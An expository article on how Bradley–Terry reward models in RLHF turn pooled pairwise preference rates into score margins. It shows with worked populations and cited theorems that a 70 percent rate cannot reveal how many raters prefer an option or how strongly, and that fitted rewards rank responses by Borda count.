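# Preference intensity and population share in Bradley–Terry choice probabilities

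## Preference rates, Bradley–Terry margins and the meanings of intensity

In a paired comparison, a person judges which of two items is better. The method suits qualities that have no natural measuring scale, such as the taste of a roast or the excellence of handwriting, and psychologists and food scientists have used it since the first half of the twentieth century. Developers of language models now use it to find out which of two responses to a prompt people prefer. The standard statistical tool for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the choices into a numerical score for each item.

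Suppose a developer shows responses A and B to a large pool of raters, and 70 percent of the labels favour A. This could mean that 70 percent of the raters prefer A, or that every rater slightly prefers A but would still pick B three times in ten because the two responses are close. It could also mean that most raters like A a little better and a few detest it. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same score difference in all of these cases.

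Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the 70 percent estimate more precise, but the developer learns nothing more about the raters. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 independent labels and about half a point with 10,000.

### From a preference rate to a margin

Call the share of all comparisons of A with B, across all raters, in which the rater chooses A the preference rate, and write it p. (Some papers call it the pooled win probability.) The Bradley–Terry model explains p with a score r for each item:

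P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Bradley and Terry originally gave each item a positive "worth" π and set the probability of choosing A over B at π_A/(π_A + π_B), a formula that Ernst Zermelo had already proposed for chess in 1929 (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). Worths of 7 and 3 give a probability of 7/10. Setting r = ln π turns the ratio of worths into a difference of scores, so the original version and the version with σ are the same model.

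Running the formula backwards gives the score difference that matches an observed rate:

r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This difference is the Bradley–Terry margin. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, so the margin is the logarithm of the odds.

| Preference rate for A | Odds | Bradley–Terry margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.5 to 1 | 0.405 |
| 70 percent | 7 to 3 | 0.847 |
| 90 percent | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |
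| 99 percent | 99 to 1 | 4.595 |

A given change in the preference rate changes the margin more near 0 or 100 percent than near 50 percent. Going from 60 to 70 percent adds 0.44 to the margin, while going from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.40. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them.

The Bradley–Terry model can fit any single pair exactly if the preference rate is strictly between 0 and 100 percent, because its one free margin can take whatever value matches that rate. A good fit to one pair is therefore no evidence that the model describes the raters correctly. Data can contradict the model only when there are more than two items. With four items, for example, the model has to produce six pairwise rates from three free score differences.

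### How reward models use the labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Developers fit it to human choices and then train a language model to produce responses that score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard recipe. Each training record is a triple: the prompt, the response y⁺ that the annotator preferred, and the response y⁻ that the annotator passed over. Training looks for the weights that minimise

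L(θ) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−[r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)])),

with the sum running over all the triples. Each term equals −ln σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. Confident wrong predictions cost the most.

It is worth seeing what this loss does to one pair on its own. Write m for the margin between A and B. If a share p of the labels favour A, the average loss per label is

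−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(m)),

and its slope with respect to m works out at σ(m) − p. The slope is zero exactly where σ(m) = p, so the best margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), the conversion in the table. At p = 0.70 the average loss is 0.693 for a margin of zero, 0.611 for a margin of 0.847, and 0.727 for a margin of 2, which is worse than having no opinion at all. Nothing about the raters enters this calculation except p.

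Real reward models are rarely trained on enough labels for one pair for this to happen. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in one comparison. The network infers the rate for A against B from labels on other, similar pairs, and its margin depends on all of them. For reward models, 0.847 is therefore an idealisation, the margin a fully flexible network would reach with unlimited data on that pair alone. It is much closer to what people compute for a leaderboard, where A and B are whole models.

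The triple does not record who made the choice, so shuffling the rater names in the original file leaves the loss unchanged. Halpern and colleagues note that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and conflicting labels as noisy readings of one common truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score also reflects how the developers sampled people, which label model they assumed and which loss they chose. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments first replace the labels on a pair with the majority verdict. This discards the preference rate, so a 70 percent preference and a 95 percent preference are both recorded as "A".

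### One wavering rater, or a draw from a population

The Bradley–Terry formula contains a probability but doesn't specify what it is a probability of. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects separate derivations of the formula, so we can't tell from the formula alone what process produced the choices. Two interpretations of the probability matter most for preference data.

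A 70 percent probability of picking A over B can describe a single rater or a population. A single rater, given the same pair on many occasions, may pick A on 70 percent of them because attention, mood and the details that stand out vary from one occasion to the next. Alternatively, each person's choice may be fixed, and 70 percent is the probability that a rater drawn at random is someone who picks A.

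The founding work in psychology, Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), starts from the observation that one person gives different answers about the same pair at different times. Thurstone says that the law applies "fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer", who judges each pair often enough to yield a proportion. He then extends it to a group in which each member judges each pair once, and acknowledges that he must now assume that the impressions of the whole group follow a bell curve. He thinks this assumption is safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting, and he makes an exception for a group "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of a specimen. A population divided between people who love A and people who hate it falls under that exception. Thurstone was less cautious by 1931, when *Rank Order as a Psychophysical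 Method* treated presenting a pair repeatedly to one subject and presenting it once to each member of a group as two ways of reaching the same result, a slight majority for the better specimen.

R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom also leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. It requires that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. The axiom constrains choice probabilities without describing a mental process behind them, and researchers traditionally applied it to one individual's repeated choices.

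Bradley and Terry are harder to place. Their interest came from taste tests, which often involve several judges, but their model assigns probabilities to pairs of items without specifying where the randomness comes from. They did recognize that pooling judges' choices can hide disagreement. Bradley reproduces an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, with five comparisons of each pair of diets per judge. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts of 8, 12 and 10 look close to indifference, and a test on them gives a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom, far below the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The test for disagreement between the judges gives about 8.5, also on 2 degrees of freedom, which is significant and shows that their preferences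 cancelled out in the pooled counts. This second test requires knowing which judge made each choice, and the training triples of a reward model don't include that information.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that the early RLHF papers used the Bradley–Terry formula without explaining what makes the labels random. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, they give what they call the canonical interpretation, which attributes the randomness to variation across a population of annotators. In this interpretation, each response has one fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and deterministically chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference in bias between responses A and B follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the Bradley–Terry formula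 results.

With a margin of 0.847, that last condition fixes the whole spread of opinion: 70 percent of raters lean towards A, about 10 percent favour A by more than 3 units, about 2 percent favour B by more than 3 units, and the average lean is exactly 0.847. Under this assumption, the margin measures how much better A is for the average rater, in units set by how much raters disagree. But the 70 percent alone cannot confirm the shape of the distribution, and a population in two hostile camps has a quite different one. Sun and colleagues remark that one can also derive the same model from fixed scores and random choices.

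Most other definitions in the field follow the population reading. Halpern and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which proposes training without a scalar reward, likewise has a randomly sampled human pick the winner. The justification for fitting a single score is closer to the other reading, since it treats the pool as one inconsistent rater whose errors average out.

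Both kinds of variation are presumably present in any real pool, and a model can hold both. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give every annotator their own utility for each response and add random noise each time they choose, so that each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula. Write d for a rater's utility gap, meaning how much more that rater values A than B. It is negative if the rater prefers B. The rater's individual choice probability, the probability that this particular person picks A when asked, is then σ(βd). The number β is choice precision: how reliably choices follow the gap. A rater with d = 1 picks A 73 percent of the time if β = 1 and 95 percent of the time if β = 3. As β approaches zero, the choices approach coin flips whatever the gap. Dong and colleagues in effect set β to 1 for everyone. The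 preference rate is the average of the individual choice probabilities:

p = average of σ(βd) over all raters.

The reward-model loss depends on the raters only through this average. Two other summaries of the same population can differ from it. The population share is the fraction of raters whose utility gap favours A, however small the gap. The average utility gap, the mean of d, depends on both how many raters prefer A and how strongly. If every rater mildly prefers A, the population share is 100 percent, even when p is 70 percent.

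### Three things called intensity

Strictly, preference intensity is the size of a rater's utility gap, regardless of its sign. In practice, people use the term for at least three things.

One meaning of intensity is consistency. A rater who picks A 99 times in 100 seems to have a stronger preference than one who picks it 60 times in 100, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives them margins of 4.595 and 0.405. These margins measure the product βd, so a small gap judged carefully can look the same as a large gap judged carelessly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts can have a "quantifiable weak preference" on which training is defensible. They warn that models of this type do not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference and answers only because the task demands it,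 or from one whose answers track surface wording or the order of presentation. If software shuffles the sides, someone who always clicks the left response will choose A half the time and look indifferent, even though their behaviour is regular.

Intensity can also mean the strength of preference that raters report. Many labelling interfaces ask how much better the chosen response is, and a rater's answer, such as "slightly" or "much", is a strength label. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude models, which ran from A far better to B far better and had no neutral point. He adds that most developers then reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the Bradley–Terry loss, so the reward model is not trained on the reported strength. Strength labels also depend on how raters use words,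 since two people with the same utility gap may differ in how readily they say "much".

The remaining sense of intensity is welfare, meaning how much difference it makes to someone's life whether they get A or B. It can differ from both of the other senses. A copy editor will always pick the response without the typo and may well mark it "much better", but loses almost nothing if the other one is published. A patient comparing two explanations of a drug's risks may be unable to tell which is more accurate and choose almost at random, even though the answer matters a great deal to their welfare. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice is not the same as preference. Choice differs even more from welfare, particularly when paid annotators judge responses that will affect someone else.

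The average utility gap has moral interest only when intensity is understood in the welfare sense. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which tries to recover the population-average preference from anonymous labellers whose preferences differ, describes that average as a utilitarian objective, one that adds up gains and losses across people. This description holds only if d measures something like welfare and a unit of d means the same for every rater. Neither condition follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who reads fitted scores as welfare is therefore adding both assumptions, which are unnecessary for predicting the next label.

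## Populations that all produce a 70 percent preference rate

The preference rate is the average of the raters' individual choice probabilities:

p = E[σ(βd)],

where E stands for the average over all raters. Statisticians call this a mixture, because each answer comes from one rater's personal Bradley–Terry model and the data file pools the answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the equation for a population in which everyone may value the options differently. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use it for a population that divides into user types.

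Infinitely many populations solve this equation for p = 0.70. Even two camps leave a lot of freedom. If a share s of the raters has gap a and everyone else has gap −b, then (with β = 1) the requirement is

s σ(a) + (1 − s) σ(−b) = 0.70,

which is one equation in three unknowns. Anyone can pick two of the numbers, within limits, and solve for the remaining one.

### Building the three populations

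In Population 1, all raters have the same weak preference. Each rater's gap, and therefore the average gap, is 0.847, the Bradley–Terry margin for 70 percent.

Raters in Population 2 have strong, opposing preferences. Some have a gap of +5 and the others −5. Since σ(5) = 0.9933 and σ(−5) = 0.0067, the share s that favours A must satisfy 0.9933s + 0.0067(1 − s) = 0.70, which gives s = 0.703. The average gap is 0.703 × 5 − 0.297 × 5 = +2.03.

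Population 3 has a mild majority and an intense minority. Suppose their shares are 80 and 20 percent, and the minority has a gap of −10. A rater with that gap picks A about once in 22,000 comparisons, so practically all the choices of A come from the majority. The majority's gap d must then satisfy 0.80 × σ(d) = 0.70, which gives σ(d) = 7/8 and d = ln 7 = 1.946. The average gap is 0.80 × 1.946 − 0.20 × 10 = −0.44.

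| Population | Share favouring A | Utility gaps | Preference rate | Average utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform and weak) | 100 percent | +0.847 for everyone | 70 percent | +0.85 |
| 2 (split and strong) | 70.3 percent | +5 or −5 | 70 percent | +2.03 |
| 3 (mild majority, intense minority) | 80 percent | +1.946 or −10 | 70 percent | −0.44 |

In Population 3, four raters in five prefer A and 70 percent of comparisons favour A, yet the average gap favours B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case with this structure. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so most of the feedback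 opposes showing the grant information. Leaving it out helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

The average gap and the preference rate can favour different options because σ is nearly flat at the extremes. If the minority's gap in Population 3 were −5 instead of −10, the preference rate would rise by only about 0.13 percentage points, but the average gap would rise by a full unit and favour A. A rater who already picks B 99 times in 100 can't lower the rate much further, however much more they come to dislike A. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) makes the general point that single comparisons from many users reveal whether E[σ(βd)] is above one half, whereas a ranking by average utility needs the sign of E[d]. In Population 3, E[σ(βd)] is 0.70 and E[d] is −0.44.

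Averaging the gaps first and then applying σ gives σ(2.03) = 0.88 for Population 2 and σ(−0.44) = 0.39 for Population 3, so neither average gap would predict the observed 70 percent. Shirali and colleagues point out that standard training in effect treats this calculation as interchangeable with applying σ first and then averaging, which is roughly right only while raters differ little. Suppose half the raters have a gap of 0.35 and half have a gap of 1.35. The average gap is 0.85, the preference rate is 69.0 percent and the margin is 0.80, so the margin is a decent estimate of the average. It is a poor estimate for Population 2, where the gaps are +5 and −5.

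The data for each population contain about 300 answers favouring B out of 1,000, but these answers come from different groups of people. In Population 1, all 300 come from people who prefer A. In Population 2, about 295 come from people who strongly prefer B, and the other 5 are slips by people who strongly prefer A. In Population 3, 100 come from the mild majority and 200 from the minority.

### Why one answer per rater cannot separate them

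Suppose a developer recruits raters one at a time, at random from a large population, and asks each of them once whether A or B is better. Before an answer arrives, two things are uncertain: which kind of rater has turned up, and what that rater will choose on this occasion. The probability of an A combines both:

P(answer is A) = Σ P(gap = d) × σ(d) = E[σ(d)] = 0.70,

with the sum running over the gaps that occur in the population. For Population 3 it is 0.80 × 0.875 plus 0.20 × 0.00005.

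Earlier answers don't change this probability, because they came from other people. If the first rater in Population 2 picks A, that rater almost certainly has a gap of +5, but the next rater is a fresh draw and still has a 70 percent chance of picking A. The answers are therefore independent draws with probability 0.70 each, and a particular sequence of n answers with k choices of A has probability

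0.70^k × 0.30^(n−k)

in all three populations. For any given sequence of ten answers with seven As, this is 0.0022, whether the raters are lukewarm or at war with each other.

This rules out every method of telling the populations apart. An estimator is a rule that takes a dataset and returns a number. If each dataset is equally likely in the three populations, so is each output of the rule. A Bayesian who starts out thinking Population 1 twice as likely as Population 2 will think so after ten answers and after ten million, because the likelihood ratio is always exactly 1. (The gaps and shares in the table are rounded. With 70.3 percent in place of the exact 70.27, Population 2 has a preference rate of 70.03 percent, and an enormous sample could pick up that difference. It would be detecting the rounding.)

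Unlimited data of this kind would determine p but not the distribution of utility gaps, so only p is identifiable in the statistical sense. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a version of this that does not assume raters follow Bradley–Terry. They code an answer as +1 for A and −1 for B, take each rater's long-run average answer, and define persistent disagreement as the variance of those averages across raters. It is zero if all raters have the same average and large if they hold stable, opposed views. With a preference rate of 70 percent and no raters who are really undecided, persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.84. It is 0 in Population 1, 0.49 in Population 3 and 0.81 in Population 2. Saravanan and colleagues also show that any test for telling apart two populations with the same rate is wrong at least half the time for one of them,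 which is no better than tossing a coin. They conclude that a developer cannot decide from anonymous binary answers alone whether to average disagreement away as noise or to personalise the system.

The sign of the average gap cannot be determined from the answers either, for the same reason. Any rule for inferring which response has the higher average utility has the same probability of choosing A in Population 1 as in Population 3. The correct conclusion is A in Population 1 and B in Population 3, so a rule that is reliable in one is usually wrong in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a broader theorem for raters who always answer the same comparison the same way. For any learning algorithm, even one given unlimited comparisons of every pair of items, there is some population for which its scores rank the items differently from average utility. Shirali and colleagues extend the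 result to any continuous model of choice. They also show that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises a loss summed over the records, cannot consistently recover the variance of the utility gaps from anonymous data.

Gölz and colleagues use a similar construction with many items. A small minority gives one special item a utility of 1 and every other item 0. The majority gives the special item 0 and all the others the same tiny positive utility. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every pair of items splits 50 to 50. The special item has the highest average utility, but swapping it with any other item would not change anything a developer could observe, so a voting rule can do no better than chance at identifying it.

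The proof assumes one answer per rater, and some real data come close to this. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, which Aiyer and Shao note is fewer than three votes per user on average. Visitors write their own prompts, so one user's votes will seldom concern the same two responses. When raters answer more often, the extra answers help only if the file records which ones came from the same person. Once the developer deletes the rater names, the data for a single pair are only the counts of As and Bs, and with enough raters the share of As approaches 70 percent in all three populations.

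### What Bradley–Terry training keeps

A vote count is a crude statistic, and someone might hope that a large neural network trained on the same records would pick up more. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what it can pick up. They make no assumption about raters or utilities and begin with the training triples themselves. Write P(x, y, y′) for the frequency of triples in which the prompt is x, the chosen response is y and the rejected one is y′. The conditional preference distribution is the probability that y wins, given that the triple involves these two responses:

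ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

For A and B this is simply the preference rate p.

Their theorem splits the expected Bradley–Terry loss into a part that training cannot change and a part that it can. Leaving out a constant factor, it reads

loss = C + average over compared pairs of KL(ω ‖ σ(m)),

where m is the model's margin for the pair, and pairs that occur more often in the data get more weight in the average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability stands in for another:

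KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. For a single pair with p = 0.70, the constant C is 0.611, which is the loss at the best margin. The divergence adds 0.082 to this loss at a margin of zero and 0.116 at a margin of 2.

Since only the divergence can shrink, training moves the model towards the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the pooled rates. This is called a projection onto the Bradley–Terry family. It depends only on the pooled rates and how often each pair occurs, so it uses no information about individual raters beyond what is already in the rates. Populations 1, 2 and 3 have the same rate for A against B, so the projection gives the same margin of 0.847 for each. When a model fits many pairs at once, the margin between A and B can also depend on the rates for other pairs, but those rates are pooled too.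 A bigger network or a longer training run brings the model closer to the projection but provides no information about how the raters' gaps are distributed.

The projection can even lose part of the pooled rates. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items. They started with win probabilities that a Bradley–Terry model could match exactly and altered them so that no such model could, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. They trained networks on samples from each version. As the number of triples grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores converged towards the same target in both cases, with the typical error falling from about 0.25 to 0.10 or less. The error in the predicted win probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original version but remained at 6.6 points on the altered one. The two datasets had different win rates but produced nearly the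 same scores. This can't happen with a single pair, where the margin and the rate determine each other.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of generating Bradley–Terry data without utilities. If the winning response is drawn from one source and the losing response is drawn independently from another, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. For example, suppose a good text generator produces A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, a bad one produces each half the time, and the good generator's output is always labeled the winner. A beats B in 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 of draws, and B beats A in 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Both generators produce the same response in the remaining draws, which are set aside, so the preference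 rate is 0.35/0.50 = 70 percent and the margin is 0.847. A developer who builds training pairs from a strong and a weak model is doing something like this, and the margin there reflects the difference between the two generators, not a rater's opinion.

### Raters who always answer the same way

If each rater gives the same answer every time, each individual choice probability is either 1 or 0. The preference rate is the average of these probabilities, so it exactly equals the share of raters who prefer A. Siththaranjan and colleagues set up their analysis this way, counting ties as one half.

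In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the limit in which βd becomes very large, whether positive or negative. Raters can reach it by having huge utility gaps or by judging small gaps very precisely. The following table shows how quickly two camps with equal and opposite gaps approach this limit when β is 1 and the preference rate stays at 70 percent.

| Size of the gap in each camp | Share favouring A | Average utility gap |
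|---|---|---|
| 0.847 | 100 percent | +0.85 |
| 1 | 93.3 percent | +0.87 |
| 2 | 76.3 percent | +1.05 |
| 3 | 72.1 percent | +1.33 |
| 5 | 70.3 percent | +2.03 |

The top row is Population 1, in which no one favours B, and the bottom row is Population 2. When the gap is about 3 or more, the preference rate is within a few points of the share.

Even if we know exactly what share of raters prefer A, we can't determine the average utility gap between A and B. If raters always answer the same way, those who slightly prefer A and those who strongly prefer it both choose A every time. Gölz and colleagues observe that classical voting theory has this difficulty because its votes are deterministic and don't reveal intensity. Random choices could help, because varying answers from one rater show that their utility gap is small relative to the noise in their choices, but detecting this requires asking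 the same rater about the pair many times. If each rater answers only once, the pooled rate doesn't show whose answers would vary.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' set-up also shows why the two kinds of variation are easy to confuse. They let each answer depend on a "hidden context" that the reward model doesn't receive, which can be the rater's identity or the rater's momentary error in judging the responses. Once the hidden context is fixed, the answer is fixed. Population 1 fits this description too, as long as the unit is a person on a particular occasion. In that population, 70 percent of those occasions favour A, but it would be false to say that 70 percent of people do.

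### Two opposite misreadings

Saying that "70 percent of people prefer A" assumes that all the disagreement comes from differences between people. The statement is true of raters with settled views and nearly true of Population 2, but everyone in Population 1 prefers A, as do 80 percent of Population 3. The share who prefer A can also be lower than 70 percent. Raters who don't favour A pick it at most half the time, so if a share s favours A, the preference rate is at most s + (1 − s)/2. A rate of 70 percent therefore requires a share of at least 40 percent. The share can be close to that minimum, so a 70 percent rate does not establish that a majority prefers A. For example, if 41 percent of raters have a gap of +10 and 59 percent have a gap of −0.034, the rate is 70 percent even though most raters slightly prefer B.

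The opposite misreading is "people prefer A by 0.85". It treats the pool as copies of one wavering rater, which is correct for Population 1. The average is also 0.85 if opinions follow the logistic spread that Sun and colleagues assume. In Population 2 nobody has a gap near 0.85, and the average is more than twice as large. In Population 3 the average is negative. Without a limit on how strongly people can feel, the rate does not bound the average. For example, giving Population 3's minority a gap of −100 lowers the average to −18.4 and leaves the rate at 70 percent. If no rater's gap exceeds 10 in either direction, a 70 percent rate is compatible with averages from −0.53 to +5.94. The lowest value comes from a population much like Population 3, with 76 percent of raters at +2.44 and 24 percent at −10.

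Work that aims to respect disagreement can still make the first misreading. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train language models that act as judges to report the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other, rather than just a verdict. This keeps the 70 percent that a majority label would throw away. But they call the result the full preference distribution and take a 50/50 split as the sign of a contentious topic, although a population of indifferent people would also produce that split. The labels in their experiments illustrate the ambiguity. They came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered under randomly chosen personas and with random sampling. Changing the persona resembles drawing a different rater, while the sampling randomness resembles one rater wavering. Li and colleagues averaged ten such answers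 to get each pair's target probability, which combines the two kinds of variation. A judge that matched its targets perfectly would report 0.70 for each of the three populations.

The 70 percent rate does mean that a rater drawn at random from any of the three populations and asked once will pick A with probability 0.70, which is enough for predicting the next label.

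## How a Bradley–Terry reward weighs numbers against intensity

Developers usually collect preferences to decide whether to use A or B, or whether to train a model towards responses like A. The right decision can differ between Populations 1, 2 and 3, because some developers care how many people prefer A and others care how much people gain from it. How far the preference rate reflects intensity depends on the size of βd, each rater's utility gap multiplied by their choice precision.

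### Small gaps count in proportion, large gaps count as votes

The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, where its slope is 1/4. A rater with a small βd therefore picks A with probability close to 1/2 + βd/4. If every rater's βd is small, averaging over the raters gives

p − 1/2 ≈ β E[d]/4.

In this linear regime the preference rate depends only on the average utility gap, so one rater with a gap of −0.4 cancels four raters with a gap of +0.1. The curve is almost flat once βd is above about 5 or below about −5, so each rater in this saturated regime counts as about one vote.

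A rater's vote weight here means 2σ(βd) − 1. This is the long-run average answer from Saravanan and colleagues' analysis, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. The average vote weight over all raters is 2p − 1.

| βd | Vote weight | Vote weight if the curve were straight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 5.00 |

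Doubling βd from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the vote weight. Doubling it from 5 to 10 raises the weight by about 1 percent.

Population 3, with its mild majority and intense minority, can be in either regime. Keep its utility gaps at +1.946 and −10 and change only the choice precision:

| β | Largest βd, ignoring sign | Preference rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 49.5 percent |
| 0.1 | 1 | 49.3 percent |
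| 0.2 | 2 | 50.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 5 | 58.2 percent |
| 1 | 10 | 70.0 percent |
| 3 | 30 | 79.8 percent |

The share favouring A is 80 percent in every row and the average gap is −0.44, in favour of B. With very noisy raters, the preference rate falls just below 50 percent, so it favours B, as the average gap does. With very precise raters, it is almost equal to the share favouring A. More precise raters therefore make the preference rate a worse guide to average utility.

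Measuring intensity from noisy raters takes many labels, though. At β = 0.05, the rate differs from 50 percent by half a percentage point, and a developer would need about 40,000 independent labels for that difference to reach two standard errors.

The 70 percent figure is not enough to tell which regime applies. In Population 1 every rater has a vote weight of 0.40, close to the 0.42 that a straight line would give, so intensity counts almost in full. In Population 2 every vote weight is +0.987 or −0.987.

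### The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count

With only two responses, the fitted score favours A whenever the preference rate is above 50 percent. With more responses, the score of A also depends on how A does against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting order is that of the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In their version, the Borda count of item a among N items is

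BC(a) = (1/N) Σ p(a over b),

where the sum runs over all N items and the comparison of a with itself counts as 1/2. It is the average probability that a beats an item picked at random. The theorem is that one item gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs. Each item's score can vary independently, without a neural network tying it to the scores of similar items. The loss includes a small penalty on squared scores, because a pair on which all raters agree would otherwise push scores towards infinity. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that the hidden context determines a rater's answer. Halpern and colleagues give a version that drops this last assumption and lets some items appear more often than others, with the Borda average weighted accordingly.

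The argument is short. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each item's score r_a is zero. Leaving out the penalty, this means

Borda count of a = average over b of σ(r_a − r_b).

The right-hand side increases with r_a, so ranking the items by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Zermelo.

In the Pell Grant example, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80 percent of the chatbot's users come from high-income families. If those users always prefer an answer without the grant information and the rest always prefer one with it, the answer without it has a Borda count of 0.65 and the answer with it has 0.35. Suppose the information lowers a high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises a low-income student's by 20. Including it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units.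 Raising the gain from 20 to 200 would not change the Borda counts, and the reward model would still score the answer without the information higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order can be wrong even when the majority and the average agree on every pair. For example, 70 percent of raters might give responses A, B, C and D utilities of 10, 2, 1 and 0, while the other 30 percent give them 0, 3, 2 and 1. All raters always choose the response with the higher utility.

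| Response | Borda count among A, B and C | Borda count among all four | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.65 | 7.0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| D | not included | 0.20 | 0.3 |

A beats each of the other responses 70 to 30 and has by far the highest average utility. But when D is added to the candidates, the fitted reward ranks B first. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, and adding D, another weak response, gives B a second unanimous win. D could be little more than a paraphrase of C. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular hazard for language models, which tend to produce the same answer in many wordings.

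The Borda count reflects intensity slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the average, over raters, of the response's percentile in each rater's own list of utilities. A rater who puts A last in a list of four therefore lowers A's score more than a rater who puts it second. But the majority's 8-unit gap between A and B counts as one place in the ranking, the same as its 1-unit gap between B and C. Halpern and colleagues describe the effect as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and they report the classic complaint that this rewards blandness.

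If a developer first replaces the labels on each pair with the majority verdict, even this trace of intensity disappears. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins three contests and B wins two, so A ranks first. Average utility also puts A first, but only because the majority here has the stronger feelings.

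Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if raters' deviations from each item's average utility are independent across items and follow the same distribution for every item, with an ordinary shape such as the normal or the uniform. This assumption is plausible when the deviations come from idiosyncratic taste and momentary error. It fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions about one kind of content vary far more than opinions about the rest.

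Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce responses with high scores. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) restates the result that RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model always chooses the Borda winner. With that penalty, the ideal trained model produces response y with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(k r(y)), where k grows as the penalty weakens. If A and B start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.847, the odds of producing A are 7 to 3 at k = 1 and about 4,800 to 1 at k = 10. Strong optimisation can therefore turn a 70 percent preference into near certainty, whichever population it came from.

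### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the lost utility with a ratio they call distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over populations. A method with a distortion of 2 can deliver as little as half the best achievable average utility.

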